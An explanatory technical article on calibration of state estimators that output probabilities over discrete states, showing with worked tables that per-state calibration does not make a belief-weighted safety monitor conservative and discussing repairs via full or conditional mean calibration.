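# Calibration of state estimators that output probabilities over discrete states

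## What does it mean for a state estimator to be well calibrated?

A state estimator infers the current state of a system from observations. The state is a fact about the system that affects what happens next and that the sensors do not show directly, such as the water level in a tank with a noisy gauge or whether the lane ahead of a self-driving car is free. Some estimators return a single best guess, while others return a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, that sum to 1. An estimator that returns beliefs is well calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match frequencies, so that the states to which it gives probability 0.8 turn out to be true about 80 percent of the time.

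At any moment the lane is either clear or blocked, and a belief about it might assign 0.2 to clear and 0.8 to blocked. "Uncertain" describes a belief that favours neither state, such as 0.5 for each, and is not a third state of the lane. When the type of obstacle matters, "blocked" is split into two states, vehicle and person. The belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) then assigns 0.6 to clear, 0.3 to vehicle and 0.1 to person.

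Such probabilities may come from a learned perception model, a neural network that engineers have trained on labelled data to turn images or other sensor readings into state probabilities. They may also come from a Bayes filter, an estimator that updates its belief at each time step with a model of how states change and how they produce observations. The definition of calibration is the same for both, since it mentions only the belief and the true state and nothing of the machinery that links them. (Camera calibration, the measurement of a lens and its mounting so that pixels correspond to directions in space, is a different subject with the same name.)

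### The definition

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, wrote the condition down for state estimators. Their subject was the safety monitor, a program that estimates, while a system runs, the probability that it will stay safe over a set period. Their monitor computes this estimate from a state estimator's belief, and their theorem about the monitor, for which the condition turns out to be too weak, assumes that the belief is calibrated. Let x(t) be the true state at time t, and let b(s) be the probability that the estimator gives to state s at that time. The estimator is well calibrated if

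P( x(t) = s | b(s) = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where the upright bar means "given that". In words: among the moments at which the estimator gives state s probability p, the system is in state s a fraction p of the time. The formula spells out only the range of p, but the gloss that Cleaveland and colleagues add is about any state s, so the natural reading applies the condition to each state in turn.

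If a well-calibrated estimator gives "blocked" a probability of 0.8 at 100 different moments, the lane should be blocked at about 80 of them. The estimator would be overconfident about obstructions at this level if the lane were blocked at only 60 of those moments, and underconfident if it were blocked at 95. Small differences can arise by chance. If the moments are independent and the true frequency is exactly 0.8, the count has a standard deviation of 4, so a result of 76 or 85 is no evidence of a fault. The same agreement must hold for every other probability the estimator uses, such as 0.1 or 0.35.

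A state estimator cannot satisfy or violate the calibration condition at a single moment. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a lane being blocked and the lane is clear, that outcome does not by itself show that the probability was wrong.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The idea comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, reprints a 1920 table in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of them, so those forecasts were a little low. The survey also quotes the UK Met Office's website, which used to explain that one would expect rain on about 80 percent of "a long run of days" with an 80 percent forecast, so a single dry day does not make the forecast wrong.

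By the 1970s, forecasters in the United States were routinely giving rain probabilities, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that they could do so reliably ("reliable" is the older word for calibrated). Under the criterion in Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of, for example, 30 percent should occur 30 percent of the time in the long run.

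A year later, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, wrote ρ(x) for the relative frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster's probability is x, and called the forecaster well calibrated if ρ(x) = x for every x in use. For an event with three or more outcomes, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature in bands of 5 °C, they required the full list of frequencies to equal the list of probabilities. They noted that a longer list makes the test harder, since a forecaster who is well calibrated for "rain" against "no rain" may no longer be well calibrated once "rain" is split into two or more kinds.

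Machine learning adopted a narrower form of the idea. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration using only a network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top prediction, and ignores the probabilities it gives to the other classes. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The paper compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence matched its accuracy.

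Cleaveland and colleagues adapted their definition from this one, changing the event in the formula from "the top prediction is correct" to "the system is in state s". Their version also covers the probabilities of states other than the top one, which can be the ones that matter for a car. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) give the example of two classifiers applied to the same picture. One assigns 0.9 to no creature, 0.1 to a person and 0 to an animal; the other assigns 0.9, 0 and 0.1. A check of top predictions cannot distinguish between them, although a driver would want to know whether the possible creature is a person or an animal.

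### Which moments the probability covers

The P in the definition is a frequency in some population of moments, so a claim of calibration is meaningful only if we know the population. For a weather forecaster, the population is a sequence of days. Even then, DeGroot and Fienberg list three ways to interpret the frequencies: as limits in an infinite sequence, as counts in a finite one, or as the subjective probabilities of an observer who is comparing forecasters. For an image classifier, Guo and colleagues take the probability over the joint distribution of images and labels, which in effect treats each test image as a fresh draw from a fixed pool of labelled images.

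A state estimator works inside a running system, where the population is harder to define because moments come in runs and neighbouring moments resemble one another. In the system that Cleaveland and colleagues describe, a controller also acts on the estimate, so the estimator's errors affect which states the system enters next, and a different controller would give the same estimator a different mix of moments. The definition leaves open whether P ranges over many runs at one fixed time step, all the time steps of many runs, or a single endless run. It also leaves open the conditions in which the runs start.

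Their experiment simulated water tanks with noisy level sensors in 500 trials of 50 time steps each, starting from levels between 40 and 60 in tanks that hold 100. To check the calibration assumption, they computed the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across all water levels and found 0.00656, which they call negligible. This is good evidence that the assumption holds for tanks that start about half full under this sensor noise and this controller, but the experiment did not test tanks that start nearly empty.

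Whether an estimator is well calibrated can depend on the population of moments used to test it. Suppose that when the estimator gives "blocked" a probability of 0.8, the lane is blocked at 90 of 100 moments by day and at 70 of 100 by night. For a fleet that drives equally by day and night, the frequency is 160 of 200, or 0.8, so the estimator is well calibrated at this level. For a fleet with three night moments for every day moment, the frequency is 300 of 400 (90 + 210), or 0.75, so the same estimator is overconfident. Pooling time steps can hide errors in the same way, because an estimator that is underconfident early in each run and overconfident later may still pass the test. Deciding which population is relevant to one particular drive is a separate problem, the choice of reference class.

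Dawid saw this looseness as an advantage, because a tester can check a forecaster without first finding a set of days that are alike in all relevant respects. The tester can choose the test days in almost any way, as long as the decision to include a day depends only on what is known before its outcome. Otherwise a tester could refute any forecaster by including only the dry days. The same freedom makes the criterion usable for a car in changing traffic. But an estimator that is calibrated on a mixed population may be miscalibrated on any given part of it. One can also require calibration separately by day and by night, and some fairness researchers have recently required it for many overlapping groups at once, which they call multicalibration. These requirements go beyond the definition and use information that the belief does not contain.

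### Three strengths of calibration

Once the population is fixed, we must still choose which moments to compare with one another. We write b for the whole belief and ŝ for its most probable state. Three conditions are common.

*Top-state calibration:* P( x = ŝ | b(ŝ) = p ) = p, for every p.

*Per-state calibration:* P( x = s | b(s) = p ) = p, for every state s and every p.

A state estimator is *fully calibrated* if P( x = s | b = q ) = q(s) for every state s and every belief q that it reports, where x is the true state and b is the reported belief.

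Top-state calibration at 0.6 requires that, among all moments when the highest probability was 0.6, the state with that probability was the true one 60 percent of the time, whichever state it was. Per-state calibration requires that, among all moments when "person" got 0.6, there was a person 60 percent of the time, whatever the other probabilities were, and that the same holds for each of the other states. Full calibration groups moments only if the entire belief was the same. Among moments with the belief (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), for example, the lane must be clear 30 percent of the time, hold a vehicle 10 percent of the time and hold a person 60 percent of the time. The definition for state estimators, applied to each state separately, is per-state calibration.

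In the literature, these conditions go by what *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) calls "a perplexing variety of names". Top-state calibration is usually called "confidence calibration", and was called "perfect calibration" in 2017. Per-state calibration is called "classwise" or "marginal" calibration, though *Hierarchies of Calibration* uses "marginal" for a much weaker condition, that the average belief equals the overall frequencies of the states. Full calibration is also called "canonical", "strong" or "joint" calibration, or "auto-calibration". "Top-label calibration" has two meanings, one stronger than the other.

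Full calibration implies both top-state and per-state calibration. The moments at which "person" got 0.6 can be divided into groups with identical beliefs. Under full calibration, a person is present 60 percent of the time in each group, and therefore 60 percent of the time overall. The same argument applies to the top state. Neither top-state nor per-state calibration implies full calibration, and neither implies the other, as Resin and colleagues show with counterexamples.

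An estimator can be top-state calibrated even when its confidence is badly wrong for every top state. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, construct a predictor whose confidence is always 0.6. Applied to the lane example, the estimator's top state is "clear" half the time, but the lane is clear at only 20 percent of those moments. The other half of the time, its top state is "person", and a person is always there. The top state is correct at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, which matches the confidence, so the estimator passes. Gupta and Ramdas's remedy is to run the check separately for each top state.

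They also found a milder version in a real network, a 50-layer classifier tested on small images in ten classes. For images with a top probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was close to that. But within this range, the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. These per-class figures rest on few images, since nearly 92 percent of the test images had a top probability above 0.9, but the pattern matches the constructed example.

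Even the repaired condition allows odd forecasts. Resin and colleagues consider a forecast that is always (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true frequencies are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. It meets the condition because the top state gets 0.4 and is true 40 percent of the time. If these probabilities were an estimator's beliefs about the lane, it would always rate "clear" as the most likely state, even though a vehicle is in the way half of the time.

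Per-state calibration without top-state calibration is rarer, and Silva Filho and colleagues treat it in a footnote. Their example has 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Probabilities given | Cases in which each state was true |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

The first state was assigned a probability of 0.4 in 20 cases and was true in 5 + 3 = 8 of them, or 40 percent. Every other assigned probability also matches the observed frequency for its state. But the highest probability was 0.4 only in the first and third groups, where the most probable state was true in 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 35 percent. The per-state check did not reveal this mismatch because it pooled the third group with the second, in which 0.4 was not the highest probability.

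### Two states

With only two states, per-state calibration and full calibration are the same condition. If the lane is either clear or blocked, the probability p of "blocked" determines the whole belief, (1 − p, p). The moments at which "blocked" got 0.8 are therefore the moments with the belief (0.2, 0.8), so both conditions compare the same groups.

With two states, top-state calibration as written does not guarantee per-state or full calibration, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both say that all three coincide. Suppose an estimator reports probabilities for a lane being clear and blocked, in that order. Half the time it reports (0.8, 0.2), and the lane is clear in 90 percent of these cases. The other half it reports (0.2, 0.8), and the lane is blocked in 70 percent of these cases. The top probability is always 0.8, and the top state is true (0.9 +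 0.7) / 2 = 0.8 of the time, so the estimator is top-state calibrated. But when it gives "blocked" a probability of 0.8, the lane is blocked only 70 percent of the time, so it is neither per-state nor fully calibrated.

The three conditions are equivalent if the top-state check is done separately for cases where "clear" is the more probable state and cases where "blocked" is, as Gupta and Ramdas recommend. The mistake probably arises because people working with two classes usually report the probability of one fixed class, such as "spam" or "rain", rather than that of the more probable class, and the claim of equivalence is true for a fixed class.

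### Six beliefs that pass two tests and fail the third

With three states, per-state calibration no longer guarantees full calibration, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues show with a small table for a classifier that makes six different predictions equally often. Here are those predictions as beliefs about the lane, in the order clear, vehicle, person, next to how often each state is true when the classifier reports that belief.

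| | Belief | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| C | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
| D | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
| E | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) |
| F | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

The highest probability is 0.6 in every row. The state with that probability is true with frequency 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B, 0.6 in C, 0.5 in D, 0.7 in E and 0.5 in F. These frequencies average 0.6, so the estimator is top-state calibrated. It would also pass a separate check for each top state, because the average is 0.6 for "person" (A and C), "vehicle" (B and D) and "clear" (E and F).

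Per-state calibration involves nine comparisons, one for each of the three states at each of three probabilities. For each state, each probability occurs in two rows, and the observed frequency is the average over those two rows.

| | Where the estimator gave 0.1 | Where it gave 0.3 | Where it gave 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (0.2 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 |
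| Vehicle | (0.2 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.1 | (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 |
| Person | (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1 | (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3 | (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6 |

All nine agree. By the definition that Cleaveland and colleagues give, this estimator is perfectly calibrated.

The estimator is not fully calibrated, and it fails in all six rows. For example, beliefs A and B both give "clear" a probability of 0.1, which is right over the two rows together, but the lane is clear at 20 of 100 moments with belief A and at none with belief B. Nobody could correct the 0.1 from that number alone, but the rest of the belief shows which way it is off. It is too low if "person" got the larger share of the remaining probability, and too high if "vehicle" did. The errors cancel only for a reader who ignores the other two probabilities, and the theorem runs into trouble because a safety monitor computes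 its estimate from the whole belief.

No entry in the table is off by more than 0.1. The example proves that the two conditions differ, but how much they differ for a real perception model has to be measured. The example also shows that passing more of the weaker checks does not guarantee full calibration. Resin and colleagues test it against their whole hierarchy and find that it satisfies all five weaker notions and fails only full calibration.

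People use weaker conditions than full calibration mainly because it covers so many groups. An estimator that rounds its probabilities to tenths can report 11 beliefs about two states, 66 about three and 1,001 about five, and full calibration is a separate claim about each. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to achieve or verify once there are four or five classes. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls the top-state condition the most common form and notes that some classifiers report only the probability of their top class, so nothing else can be checked. He adds that the weakness of this condition could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on an unlikely but severe outcome. An example is a person being in the lane when the estimator gives that a probability of 0.1.

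### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

An estimator can be fully calibrated and still give almost no information about the current state. Suppose that over all the driving in question, the lane is clear 90 percent of the time, holds a vehicle 8 percent of the time and holds a person 2 percent of the time. An estimator with no sensors outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) at every moment. Because it only ever outputs one belief, the only group to check contains every moment, and the frequencies in that group match the belief. The estimator is therefore fully calibrated, but it assigns a 2 percent probability to a person being in the lane whether or not one is there.

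Early work on calibration recognized that a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts the long-term frequency of rain, and DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless". In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one, another says 50 percent every day, and both are calibrated.

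The two differ in informativeness, which is how far beliefs vary from case to case and from the base rates. Informativeness is distinct from accuracy, the share of moments at which the top state is the true one. Suppose the blind estimator gets a crude radar that reports only "echo" or "no echo". Out of 1,000 moments, 200 bring an echo, and the lane is clear at 120 of these, has a vehicle at 64 and has a person at 16. Of the 800 moments without an echo, 780 are clear, 16 have a vehicle and 4 have a person. An estimator that reports these frequencies will give clear, vehicle and person probabilities of (0.60, 0.32, 0.08) after an echo and (0.975, 0.02, 0.005) otherwise. It is fully calibrated, like the blind one. Its accuracy is also the same, because "clear" is the top state in both beliefs and the lane is clear at 900 of the 1,000 moments. But its probability of a person is 16 times higher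 with an echo than without one, which is information a car can use.

The radar estimator is one instance of a general recipe. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that for any function h of the observation, the estimator that reports

P( state | h(observation) )

is fully calibrated. The function h can be anything: the radar echo, the brightness of one pixel, the hour of the day. The reason is short. The function sorts the moments into groups, and every moment in a group receives that group's true state frequencies as its belief. If two groups happen to have the same frequencies they receive the same belief, and merging them changes nothing. So whenever the belief is q, the states occur with frequencies q.

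If h is constant, all moments fall into one group and the result is the base-rate estimator. If h keeps every detail of the observation, the result is the true probability of each state given all the sensor data, which is the best any estimator could do with those sensors. Each way of discarding only some of the information gives a calibrated estimator between these extremes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues find this encouraging, because the ideal estimator is almost impossible to find but a calibrated one may not be. However, the recipe uses true frequencies. Someone who builds the radar estimator from a few hundred labelled moments will have only approximate frequencies, and these will be wrong if the car then moves to streets with more pedestrians.

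A forecaster can be calibrated without understanding the process at all. Dawid describes one who each day reports, in essence, the share of rainy days so far. If that share settles to some value, the forecasts end up calibrated, whatever the weather pattern. If wet days tend to follow wet days, the forecaster misses this, and the ordinary calibration check won't reveal the omission, but a check of only the days that follow rain will. The same is true of a lane estimator that ignores the fact that a lane blocked a second ago is probably still blocked.

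An estimator can also be accurate without being well calibrated. Suppose it always gives 0.6 to the true state and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the others. The state it rates most likely is always the true one, so its accuracy is 100 percent, but it is badly calibrated because the states to which it gives 0.6 are true every time, not 60 percent of the time. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, call accuracy and calibration complementary and mention the more familiar case of a model that is highly accurate but overconfident.

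One calibrated estimator can be more informative than another, and DeGroot and Fienberg make this precise. They call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could replace each one at random, according to fixed odds, and get calibrated forecasts that behave like B's. The radar estimator is more refined than the blind one because one can ignore its beliefs and write down the base rates, but cannot recover its beliefs from the base rates. Among all calibrated forecasters, the one that always gives the base rates is therefore the least refined, and the one that always gives 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) links this ordering to the scoring rules that statisticians use to grade forecasts over any finite number of outcomes, and shows that calibration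 and informativeness each improve the score.

The ordering is only partial. One estimator might use a camera that is good at telling people from vehicles, and another might use a radar that is good at telling a clear lane from an obstructed one. Both estimators can be fully calibrated even if neither one's beliefs can be derived from the other's.

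## Does a calibrated state estimate give a calibrated safety estimate?

A car's safety monitor converts the state estimator's belief into a probability that the car will stay safe for the next few seconds. With only two states, well-calibrated beliefs produce safety estimates that are well calibrated, or at least cautious, provided the rest of the monitor is sound. With three or more states, per-state calibration is not enough to guarantee this, and the published theorem to the contrary relies on a step that fails. The theorem does hold under full calibration, or under a weaker condition that is much easier to check.

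### How the monitor works

Cleaveland and colleagues wanted their monitor's estimates to be conservative, which means that

P( safe | estimate = p ) ≥ p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a safety monitor is conservative, the system stays safe at least 90 percent of the time when the monitor reports a 0.9 probability of safety. Every calibrated estimate is conservative, but so is an estimate that is always 0, so a useful monitor's estimates must also be close to the true frequency of safety.

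Most of the computation happens before the system runs. Engineers divide the continuous state space into finitely many boxes, such as water levels between 40 and 41. They build a model that allows a transition from one box to another if some control command can take the system from a point in the first box to a point in the second. A box may have transitions to several others, and the model assigns probabilities to estimation errors but not to these transitions. To get the error probabilities, the engineers simulate the system and make a histogram of the differences between the estimated and true states. For example, a car's estimated speed might be 2 to 3 m/s too high with probability 1/7.

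A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a finite model, then finds the probability that the model avoids every unsafe state for the next T steps, for each box s and command u. Where the model leaves a choice open, the program assumes the option that is worst for safety. The result, G(s, u), is therefore a lower bound on the model's chance of staying safe. The engineers store these values in a table.

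While the system runs, the monitor looks up G for every state and averages the values, weighted by the belief:

M = Σ b(s) · G(s, u), summed over all states s.

Suppose the car keeps its speed and G is 1 for a clear lane, 0 for a lane with a vehicle, and 0.5 for a lane with a person, who may step aside in time. If the belief is 0.6 for clear, 0.3 for vehicle and 0.1 for person, the monitor reports 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65.

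A simpler version of the monitor looks up G only for the estimator's best guess, which for a water level is the mean of the belief. This can badly underestimate the risk. If the filter assigns equal probability to levels of 2 and 60, the mean is 31, a safe level, even though the tank is about to run dry in half of such cases.

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) presented the closest earlier design in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. They also estimated the risk of a hidden state from observations, but found that tracking the possible beliefs exactly can take exponentially growing memory when a model contains both probabilities and nondeterministic choices. Their practical alternative runs a model checker on the observations as they arrive. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid both exact tracking and runtime model checking by taking the belief from the system's existing estimator,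 so their guarantee depends on the quality of that belief.

### The theorem and the step that fails

The theorem has three assumptions:

- *Model conservatism:* the real system is at least as safe as the model, so P( safe | x = s ) ≥ G(s) for every state s.
- *Calibration:* the estimator is per-state calibrated.
- *Independence:* given the true state, whether the system stays safe does not depend on the monitor's estimate.

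(Here and below, the command u is fixed, which keeps the formulas short.) The conclusion is that M is conservative.

The proof starts by splitting the moments with estimate p according to the true state:

P( safe | M = p ) = Σ P( safe | x = s, M = p ) · P( x = s | M = p ).

By independence, the first factor is simply P( safe | x = s ). Cleaveland and colleagues then appeal to calibration to replace the second factor with b(s), which gives

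P( safe | M = p ) = Σ P( safe | x = s ) · b(s).

Because the model is conservative, each P(safe | x = s) is at least G(s). The sum is therefore at least Σ G(s) · b(s), which is p by the monitor's definition.

The proof goes wrong when it replaces P(x = s | M = p) with b(s). This step requires a fact about moments that share the same monitor output, which depends on the probabilities of all the states. Per-state calibration concerns only moments that share the same probability for one state. The notation also has a smaller problem. Different beliefs can produce the same M, so b(s) need not be a single number among the moments with M = p.

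### A counterexample

The following counterexample is a new derivation that draws on two papers. It uses the monitor's formula with the six-belief table of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, which is per-state calibrated but not fully calibrated, and the values of G given above (1 for clear, 0 for vehicle and 0.5 for person). If G is the exact probability that the car stays safe in each state, and nothing else affects the outcome, then all three assumptions of the theorem hold.

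| | Belief (clear, vehicle, person) | True frequencies | Monitor's estimate | True probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| E | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
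| F | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The six estimates are all different, so conditioning on the estimate is the same as conditioning on the belief. The monitor overstates safety for beliefs B, C and F. For example, when it outputs 0.60, the car stays safe only half the time. This contradicts the theorem, so it is false as stated.

Averaged over the six beliefs, the estimate and the true probability are both 0.50. Per-state calibration makes the average belief equal to the overall frequencies of the states, so a monitor with an exact G is right on average. The errors are in the individual estimates, which are what a car has to act on.

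The error in the safety estimate can also be larger than 0.10. If the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are replaced with 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, in the same six orders, and the true frequencies of "clear" and "vehicle" shift by 0.30 in the same directions as before, every per-state check still comes out exactly right. But for the belief (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), the true frequencies are (0.07, 0.63, 0.30), so the monitor reports a 0.52 probability of staying safe when the car stays safe 22 percent of the time.

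Per-state calibration is enough for some systems. With two states, it is the same as full calibration, so the theorem holds. The theorem also holds with three states if two of them have the same G. For example, if a vehicle and a person were equally dangerous, M would depend only on the probability of "clear", which per-state calibration covers. The problem can arise only with at least three states and a G that distinguishes between them, as in most systems that anyone would want to monitor.

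### Two ways to repair the theorem

Full calibration is enough. Take all the moments with M = p and group them by their whole belief. In the group with belief q, the state is s a fraction q(s) of the time. Over all the groups together, P( x = s | M = p ) is therefore the average of b(s) among the moments with M = p. With that average in place of b(s), the rest of the proof goes through:

P( safe | M = p ) ≥ Σ G(s) · E[ b(s) | M = p ] = E[ M | M = p ] = p,

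where E stands for the average. The other two assumptions stay as they were. If the controller computes its command from the belief alone, letting the command vary changes nothing. If the command also depends on the past, full calibration has to hold separately among the moments with each command. The water tanks below are such a case, since a tank that has started to fill keeps asking for water until its estimated level reaches 90.

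Real estimators are never exactly calibrated, but a small miscalibration adds only a limited error to the safety estimate. For any one belief, that error is at most the range of G (its highest value minus its lowest) times half the sum of the absolute differences between the belief and the true frequencies. In the table above, this bound is 1 × 0.1, and the error equals it in all six rows. Such errors can go unnoticed when the model is pessimistic. If the system is much safer than G indicates in every state, the belief can be somewhat wrong before the monitor overstates safety.

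Full calibration asks for more than the monitor needs. The proof uses the belief only through the weighted average of G, so it is sufficient that

E[ G(x) | M = p ] = p, for every p that the monitor reports.

This condition means that, across the moments when the monitor's expected value of G is 0.6, G at the true state averages 0.6. Independence and model conservatism then give P( safe | M = p ) ≥ E[ G(x) | M = p ] = p. For the safety estimate to be conservative, it is enough that E[ G(x) | M = p ] is at least p. The table fails this test, since G at the true state averages only 0.50 when M is 0.60.

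Statisticians call this condition conditional mean calibration. Resin and colleagues list it among requirements that each concern a single summary of a forecast. Gneiting and Resin had earlier proved in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) that full calibration implies calibration of the mean and of many other summaries. The converse is false, because if vehicles and people had the same G, an estimator could constantly confuse them and still satisfy the condition.

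This condition is far easier to test than full calibration because it involves one number per moment instead of a whole list. Testers need a log of the monitor's outputs and the true states, from which they can look up G, so they do not have to wait for crashes, which are rare. However, the condition is specific to one G. An estimator that meets it for a car that keeps its speed may fail it for a car that brakes, or for a longer time horizon. Decision calibration, which concerns the expected losses of actions, is likewise specific to the loss function.

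### The water tanks

The two water tanks in the simulation by Cleaveland and colleagues drain at 4.3 units per step. A central controller can send 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. A tank signals for water when its estimated level falls below 10, and it fails if it runs empty or overflows at 100. With 101 levels per tank and five combinations of control commands, the table G has 51,005 entries. Computing them for a horizon of ten steps took a server about 24 hours.

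Of the 500 trials, each 50 steps long, 74 ended in a failure. The researchers compared the monitor that uses the full belief with two others, one that uses the filter's mean level and one that looks up G at the true level, which a real monitor would not have. They used four metrics. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between estimate and observed frequency, with the estimates grouped into ten bins. The one-sided error counts only the bins in which the estimate was too high. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

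| Monitor | ECE | One-sided error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the belief | 0.0157 | 0.00818 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Full belief | 0.00252 | 0.000899 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.00459 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

The monitor that uses the full belief has by far the smallest calibration errors. In a trial where a tank overflowed at step 42, its safety estimate began to fall around step 30, about as early as a ten-step horizon allows.

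The calibration errors are less impressive than they look because failures were rare. Each failed trial has about ten moments with a failure in the next ten steps, so only about 740 of 25,000 moments, or 3 percent, are followed by a failure that soon. A monitor that always reported a 0.97 probability of safety would have almost no calibration error, and its Brier score would be about 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, close to those in the table. The AUC is more informative because that constant monitor would score 0.5.

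Cleaveland and colleagues describe the mean-level and true-state monitors as conservative in every bin they plot, but they plot only bins with at least 50 moments. The monitors' one-sided errors of 0.00818 and 0.00459 are hard to reconcile with this description, because the bins with fewer than 50 moments hold so few of the moments overall.

The experiment supports the monitor but not the theorem as stated, because it did not test the faulty step. The estimator was a Bayes filter with a known noise level and a correct model of the tanks. Such a filter outputs, up to rounding, the true probability of each level given the sensor readings, so it is fully calibrated, not just per-state calibrated. A learned perception model is not guaranteed to be. Cleaveland and colleagues checked the estimator by computing an ECE across water levels, which would not have distinguished full calibration from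 per-state calibration.

### Does the belief affect safety?

Full calibration does not ensure that the independence assumption holds, and the tank results give a reason to doubt that it does. The monitor that used the full belief separated safe from unsafe moments almost as well as the one that used the true state (0.867 against 0.870). Cleaveland and colleagues found this surprising, since a belief gives only uncertain information about the state. They suggest that the belief also contains information about how well the estimator will perform in the near future.

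If they are right, the assumption is false. Suppose a tank is at level 8 but its filter estimates 30. Because the estimate is above 10, it does not trigger a request for water, so this tank is more likely to run dry than one at level 8 with an accurate filter. The two tanks therefore have different chances of staying safe despite having the same true level. The filter that wrongly reports 30 also produces the higher safety estimate, so the tank in more danger is rated safer.

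The natural remedy is to treat the estimator as part of the system. A state would then consist of the water level and the current belief about it, or at least the current estimation error, and G would depend on both. This would enlarge the model and add to the computation needed for model checking, which was already the most demanding step. Cleaveland and colleagues left the question to future work. It matters wherever a controller acts on the same estimate that the monitor uses.

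### Making the model conservative

There is also no proof of model conservatism for the tanks. The model covers every movement that the real dynamics allow, but its error histogram describes the estimator's average behaviour, and the estimator may do worse than that in a particular state. The true-state monitor's good results are indirect evidence that the model was cautious enough.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem for an obstacle detector in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each bin. They then widen each interval by the amount that detection appears to vary within the bin, according to a logistic curve fitted to all the data. The model checker takes the worst case over all the intervals. The safety bound holds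 with a chosen level of confidence, provided the curve does not understate the variation within a bin.

One test of this used emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11. The data for the model were 181,000 images from 500 runs at constant speed. In another 500 runs with the braking system active, the car crashed 330 times. The computed range of safety probabilities contained the observed rate for every bin width tested, whereas the range from a model without confidence intervals never did. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they treat the images as independent, and neighbouring frames of one run are not.

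This work improves G but does not change the belief. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors that have no separate estimator. The model gives an interval for each probability, and the monitor computes the risk from the whole sequence of observations under the worst-case model within those intervals. The monitors do not require a calibrated belief, but the intervals must contain the system's true probabilities.

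### Combining monitors of separate assumptions

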